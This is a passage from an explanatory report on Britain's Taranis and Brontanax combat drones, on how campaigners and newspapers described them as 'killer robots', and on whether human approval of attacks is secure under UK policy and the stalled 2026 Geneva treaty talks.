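The 2022 test still appears to be the official position in late 2026. The head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, said in November that technology "must enhance human judgement, not replace accountability", according to Forces News' *Airpower*. That principle does not specify who must approve an attack. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) counts £5 billion for military drones and more than £5 billion for military AI in the government's new four-year investment plan.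 Britain also had three defence secretaries in the summer of 2026, which shows how soon a minister who gives an assurance can leave office.

### Brontanax

On 22 July 2026, at the Farnborough air show, BAE unveiled Brontanax, a collaborative combat aircraft. It is an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, and like Taranis it is about the size of a Hawk. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said at the show that the government would adopt it as an "operational concept demonstrator" and fly it in 2027, as Young reported. *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the RAF plans to use what it learns from Brontanax in its Storm Fighter programme, which is meant to produce an operational aircraft by the early 2030s. Brontanax is a demonstrator, as Taranis was, but it is much closer to being bought. The government has committed £300 million to Storm Fighter, and BAE hopes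 to have its aircraft in service by 2030.

BAE also intends Brontanax for electronic warfare and strikes on air and ground targets, according to its announcement, *First British Designed Collaborative Combat Aircraft Unveiled*. Neither the announcement nor the company's *Brontanax* page explains who would authorise the drone to fire. They say only that a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander can operate it "from range". TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK's Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) noted that BAE had given no details of the autonomy system or of how far the drone could act without human control.

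The nearest thing to a promise is in BAE Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft*, a general page about this type of aircraft that features Brontanax. BAE writes that such aircraft find targets and share intelligence "with meaningful human command and control retained throughout". This sounds stronger than the 2014 phrase about a human operator, and it borrows from the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, which requires a person to have real, informed control over each attack. But BAE does not define its phrase. The old Taranis leaflet was plainer, since it assigned a mission commander to verify the target and authorise the release.

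The operator may also have changed. In 2010 the MOD promised crews on the ground, but Brontanax may be controlled by a pilot flying a fighter, as in QinetiQ's 2007 Tornado trial. That pilot would have less time to study each target image than a commander at a desk, but might have a better view of the battle and a shorter radio link to the drone.

BAE has said more about how it thinks military autonomy in general should work. In BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), the company's technology director, Robert Merryweather, describes an imaginary team of drones hunting for mobile air defences. Simple software handles reflexes such as avoiding collisions. Faster tactical reasoning moves the drones around when they detect something, and a slower planner keeps revising the mission. A "deterministic" layer, which always produces the same result from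 the same input, sits above these systems. It checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographical limits before the drones carry it out. The drones find a target, plan a strike and then stop, because a person must make the next decision.

This is better than a bare assurance because it puts human approval at a definite point in the software. Engineers can test a fixed set of rules far more thoroughly than an AI planner, and the planner cannot override those rules even if it generates a plan to attack. If Taranis had a comparable layer, BAE never described it publicly.

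But the layer is only as strict as the rules people load into it. If a government decided that one authorisation could cover every missile launcher in a valley until noon, the software could enforce that rule as reliably as one requiring approval for each launcher. Marrison's point from 2016 therefore still applies. Fixed rules also can't correct a factual mistake. If the recognition software labels a lorry as a launcher, an attack on it may pass every check that depends on the label, and the person giving approval would have to notice the mistake.

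Merryweather's example also recalls the old British definition, because the operator gives the drones a "mission intent" and they work out how to pursue it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* reports that BAE calls Brontanax's autonomy "goal-based". Whether such software understands intent in the sense the MOD meant is debatable, but it comes closer than Taranis did with its waypoints and target criteria. In 2017 the ministry thought a machine that met its definition was unlikely, but the prospect now looks less remote.

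BAE has not said that Brontanax has this rule-checking layer. The best recent evidence of how the company handles approval with live weapons comes from a boat trial. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes how an operator identified a target as a threat and authorised the attack, and BAE's control system then fired a remotely operated weapon from about a kilometre away. The authorisation covered only that target. This procedure is close to the one in the Taranis leaflet, but the trial used real ammunition. BAE said the system scored direct hits at that range, while a former Royal Marine working the same weapon by hand had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. The comparison is a good argument for letting a machine aim, but it is no evidence that a machine should choose the target, because the operator had already chosen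 it.

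## Why did campaigners and newspapers call Taranis a killer robot, and were they right?

Taranis got its reputation as a "killer robot" because it could search for targets by itself and its makers advertised "full autonomy". Campaigners had good reason to cite it as a step towards autonomous weapons. But no published account of its trials supports the claim that it could attack without a person's approval. Some of the documents that made Taranis notorious mention the approval step, which newspapers tended to describe vaguely or leave out.

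### How Taranis entered the debate

Noel Sharkey raised concerns about Taranis when the Ministry of Defence (MOD) unveiled it in July 2010. The launch material described a "fully autonomous intelligent system". It also referred to "deep missions", a phrase Sharkey told New Scientist was jargon for missions beyond the reach of a remote pilot. According to The Journal's *Britain unveils drone fighter plane prototype*, he wanted to know whether such aircraft would choose and destroy their own targets, because they "certainly will not have the intelligence" to tell civilians from combatants.

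This was the right question, but the answer wasn't in the jargon. An aircraft too far away to steer can still send back a picture and wait for a human decision, as Taranis later did. The charity Landmine Action went further than Sharkey and called the technology "as indiscriminate as landmines". A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, so the comparison would only fit an aircraft that attacked without human approval.

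In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, launched the following April and called for a ban on developing, producing or using them. Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that the ban had to come before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine" made the weapons impossible to stop. This helps to explain the interest in Taranis, since people who want to ban a weapon before it exists have to point to prototypes.

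Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, gave Taranis its most prominent mention in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which listed it among six examples of robotic systems with some degree of autonomy. He wrote that it could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but "can only engage with a target when authorized by mission command". He asked states to declare national moratoria while they discussed the subject. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

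The British group Article 36 was careful at first. In April 2015 it and four other organisations wrote to the foreign secretary, and it published the letter as *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015). The letter did not mention Taranis, but a photograph of the aircraft appeared above it, and the caption included the words "humans are currently expected to remain in the loop".

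Article 36 left that qualification out a year later. Its April 2016 briefing, *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, described Taranis as an autonomous system that had been testing "target location and engagement". "Location" was fair, but "engagement" was misleading because the briefing didn't mention that the attacks were simulated and that a person had to approve them.

Drone Wars UK's 2018 report, *Off the Leash*, says that Taranis "appears" able to attack autonomously. Its case study of the aircraft also notes BAE's statement that mission command would verify each target, but its short summary omits this step and says that Taranis "reportedly" had the ability to attack autonomously.

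### How "search" became "search and destroy"

The change is clearest in the Independent's February 2014 report on the first flights. Owen wrote that the designers boasted Taranis could "search for and destroy enemy targets", dodge missiles and defend itself against enemy aircraft, all without human intervention. None of the BAE statements he quoted made that claim. Heyns had used similar material from BAE's website a year earlier, including the part about self-defence, but he had written that after searching for targets Taranis would need permission to attack them, a step Owen left out.

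The same article contained evidence against that sentence. A BAE spokesperson said a controller would monitor the aircraft "at all times", and an RAF officer said that although it could fly itself, "it will not be used in that way". Neither said outright that a person must approve each attack, so readers could not easily tell which account to believe.

The self-defence claim also deserves more suspicion than it received. An armed aircraft that could shoot down an attacker without permission would be an important exception to the rule requiring it. But Taranis carried no weapons, and no account of its trials describes it fighting another aircraft. The claim was probably about what a later aircraft might do.

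The main problem with the June 2016 coverage was that it confused Taranis with an aircraft that did not exist. BAE had talked to journalists about what a future customer might want. The Times headline, which Burt cites, was fairly careful: "RAF drone could strike without human sanction". The Daily Express said the "unmanned test plane can seek and destroy heavily defended targets", which presented a possible future ability as a current one. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the coverage referred to "the RAF's new artificially intelligent drone", although the RAF had no such drone on order.

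UK Defence Journal, a defence news site, published a correction pointing out that British rules of engagement did not allow drones to attack without human approval. Its wording closely follows the ministry's blog post, so it was not an independent check. It also left out half of the ministry's summary of the newspapers' claims, which was that the ability to attack without approval would be included in case those rules changed. The correction therefore did not address the more serious claim.

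In 2018, The Independent described the aircraft more accurately but overstated what the government was doing. *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals* said only that Taranis could fly, plot routes and locate targets autonomously. Its headline, based on Burt's research into military funding, implied that the government was already building autonomous lethal drones. But Burt told the paper that Britain was developing "underpinning technology", and that a truly autonomous lethal drone was "a real possibility" in the foreseeable future.

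### Was it one permission away from attacking alone?

Burt described remotely controlled armed drones as a "halfway house" towards autonomous weapons, because engineers can add new features one at a time. Heyns had similarly argued that robots develop in small steps, which makes it hard to find a clear line at which to regulate them. Taranis is an example, since only the approval step separated an armed version from an autonomous weapon.

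That does not mean Britain was close to having an autonomous weapon that worked well. If the commander had to reject many of the aircraft's proposals, the aircraft would often have attacked the wrong targets without a commander. Campaigners would still have had reason to worry, because an unreliable autonomous weapon may be more dangerous than a reliable one.

A better reply is that requiring human permission matters even if the requirement could easily be removed, just as a bank's rule requiring a second signature for large payments matters even though the bank could drop it. In their 2014 article for the University of Birmingham, David Omand and Nicholas Wheeler said British safeguards "effectively defuse the scare stories" as long as a pilot remains at the centre of the decision. They thought removing the pilot completely would be a different and more troubling matter.

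How much the permission matters depends on what the person knows. Heyns warned that a supervisor who can override a machine may be out of the loop in practice, because the machine decides too quickly or the supervisor can't see the information behind its decision. Speed was less of a problem with Taranis, since it waited for an answer, but the commander still depended on an image the aircraft had selected.

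### Could a later government drop the human check?

The check could be removed, because it depended on policy and on rules of engagement that ministers can change. How likely that was is harder to judge. Heyns pointed out that armed forces first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and ruled out attacks because of the consequences they expected. When a technology offers an advantage, he wrote, "initial intentions are often cast aside".

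He also said governments would be tempted by autonomous weapons because machines react faster than people and an autonomous aircraft can carry on behind enemy lines after losing its radio link. The second reason applies strongly to a stealth drone like Taranis.

Drone Wars UK put the argument more strongly in 2016, saying that once companies produce such technology it becomes "almost impossible" for states not to deploy it. The history of Taranis counts against this, because Britain had a flying demonstrator and a company eager to do more with it, but ordered nothing. The reasons seem to have been cost, Brexit and the F-35 rather than moral restraint, so the case gives no reason to expect a government to keep the human check on an aircraft it does buy.

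Defenders of the government could fairly answer that a country can leave a treaty just as it can change a policy. But leaving a treaty is a public act that usually requires notice, while a change to secret rules of engagement might not become known for years.

### Did the funding contradict the promise?

Burt argued that Britain's claim to oppose autonomous weapons was "at odds with the evidence", and much of the evidence he cited was about funding. Besides Taranis, he pointed to the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which spent about £14.4 million on unmanned aircraft in 2015–16, more than three-quarters of it through outside contracts. From 2013 BAE led a research programme for the laboratory on intelligent unmanned systems. One project in the programme was meant to let a single operator run four drone missions at once, with help from an on-screen "virtual intelligent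 operator".

This shows that Britain wanted more capable drones that needed fewer people, but not that it wanted them to attack without permission. Other projects on Burt's list covered portable power supplies, delivering supplies to troops and landing a drone in a small space. Software that plots a route or recognises a lorry is useful in surveillance drones and in armed drones, whether or not they need permission to attack, so funding it reveals little about which kind a government intends to build. Burt observed that civilian companies, including the makers of driverless cars, were leading the field.

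Still, Taranis indirectly weakens the promise. BAE was reportedly working on the basis that a future customer might require autonomous attack, and the ministry was paying for much of the technology such an aircraft would use. A government can keep an option open without having decided to use it, but "no intention" is less reassuring than it would be from a country with no such programme, because the government would need less time and money to act on a change of mind.

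In 2018 a ministry spokesperson told the Independent that there was no intent to develop weapons that operate "entirely without human input". This left the same loophole as the ministry's older wording about the chain of command, because launching a drone could count as human input.

### Can machines tell civilians from fighters?

Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish between fighters and civilians. Heyns concluded that using an autonomous weapon would be unlawful wherever it could not reliably make that distinction. He expected trouble because sensors were inadequate and robots had difficulty understanding context. It would be hard for a robot to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering. In a guerrilla war, fighters may wear no uniform and be identifiable only by their behaviour.

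The law also requires proportionality, which means the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. This judgement changes from hour to hour, because destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and almost none the next day. Even a drone that recognised the bridge perfectly would need information about the column to apply this rule.

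Heyns also took the case for autonomous weapons seriously. Robots do not kill from panic, anger or revenge. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger to protect himself, but a robot can move closer and fire only if someone shoots at it. Some experts thought that if robots ever followed the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them. Heyns concluded that whether a robot could meet the legal standard depends on the situation. One that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

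Taranis provides almost no evidence on this, because no one has published its error rate. Burt gave figures from Project Maven, an American programme for analysing drone video. In its first real trials, in 2017, the software correctly identified objects such as people, vehicles and buildings about 60 per cent of the time, rising to about 80 per cent after a week of corrections. Those figures are nine years old, and they measure an easier task than the law requires, because software can correctly label every person in a video without identifying which of them are civilians.

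Sharkey therefore had good reason in 2010 to demand to know how such an aircraft would tell civilians from combatants. His claim that it "certainly" could not was plausible for the technology of the time, but it was a prediction about machines in general, and nothing Taranis did confirmed or refuted it.

### Regulate rather than ban?

Some people agreed that Taranis was leading towards killer robots but still opposed a ban. Simpson (2014) called the aircraft "a step towards killer robots taking to the sky" in *Killer robot drones are like drugs*, published nine days after the ministry disclosed the first flights. He proposed treating such robots like medicines. A regulator would test each weapon and allow its use only if it obeyed the laws of war at least as reliably as soldiers do. He argued that this would also settle who was responsible when an approved weapon made a mistake, because the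 regulator would answer for the overall results.

The proposal is attractive because, if a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. But Taranis shows how different military testing is from drug testing. The ministry helped to pay for the aircraft, was its likely customer and kept the test objectives secret, so outsiders could not have checked a verdict that it was safe. An enemy will also try to fool a weapon's sensors, so good results on a test range may not last long in a war.

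Taranis was a demonstrator and never carried a bomb, so anyone who called it a killer robot in the literal sense was wrong. People who cited it as a warning had a stronger case, because the government built it partly to help decide what armed aircraft to buy.

### Would Brimstone have been a better example?

Britain already had a weapon that came closer to full autonomy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, which in one mode finds its own target after launch. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air power researcher Justin Bronk says operators assign the missiles a target grid, where they "go and find and kill tanks" or other vehicles. The missiles also communicate with one another to avoid hitting the same vehicle twice. Bronk called Brimstone the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine up to that point.

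In that mode, no one checks the individual vehicle before the Brimstone missile hits it, whereas Taranis needed human permission to attack. Brimstone therefore fits the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon much better than Taranis does. Heyns's list had a similar imbalance because it put Taranis beside Israel's Harpy, which detects and destroys radar transmitters without further instructions.

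But a missile like Brimstone is in the air only briefly, while a drone might search a larger area for much longer, and that combination worried Richard Moyes of Article 36. Taranis was therefore the better example of where the technology might lead. Focusing on it probably also suited the campaign for a pre-emptive ban, which would have been harder to argue for if people had learned that the RAF already had something similar. That focus was still a missed opportunity, because discussing Brimstone would have forced both sides to say how large an area they would let a weapon search, and for how long.

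### Taranis and the argument over a treaty

The British government maintained that a new treaty was unnecessary because it had no intention of developing autonomous weapons and existing law already required states to review new weapons. That duty comes from article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group Article 36 is named. In 2016 the group wrote that Britain appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law on autonomous weapons, and that Britain had taken similar positions early in talks on landmines and cluster munitions.

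Britain has a sound point. It is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters where both are present, and a new treaty would not make it any more illegal. The weakness of relying on existing law is that each country reviews its own weapons, often in secret. The campaign group Article 36 objected that this left states to judge the legality of weapons they wanted to acquire.

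Campaigners used Taranis to show why a national promise was not enough. This was probably their best use of the aircraft, because they did not have to prove that Taranis could attack by itself, only that Britain was developing the relevant technology and could change its promise. If Britain really had no intention of building autonomous weapons, it would have given up little by agreeing to a treaty.

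The treaty campaigners wanted might not have stopped Taranis. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each attack. An aircraft could have met that standard if it gave its commander a good image of the target and enough time and information to refuse. The treaty would, however, have made the commander's approval compulsory, so that a later government could not quietly remove it.

No such treaty exists. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states had wanted a new law and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to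 negotiate one within a year. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. After an all-night session, the states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the UN talks will continue until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak result to American as well as Russian opposition. For Britain, the human role in an attack therefore still depends mainly on national policy and the general laws of war, as it did when Taranis was flying.

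### Do campaigners still cite Taranis?

Taranis is no longer prominent in the British campaign. Drone Wars UK's main page on killer robots, *Killer Robots Are Coming Unless We Act Now!*, lists *Off the Leash* among the group's publications but does not name the aircraft.

Campaigners now apply the argument they made about Taranis to newer systems. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* discusses Asgard, a British Army network for finding and striking targets, which the army has used with one-way attack drones. Asgard keeps a human in the loop, but officials suggested that this could change. The i Paper reported that the system was "technically capable of running without human oversight", and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. Asgard gives campaigners a stronger case than Taranis did, because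 Taranis had no weapons and the BAE manager in 2016 had said only that the rules might change, not that the aircraft could already operate without a person.
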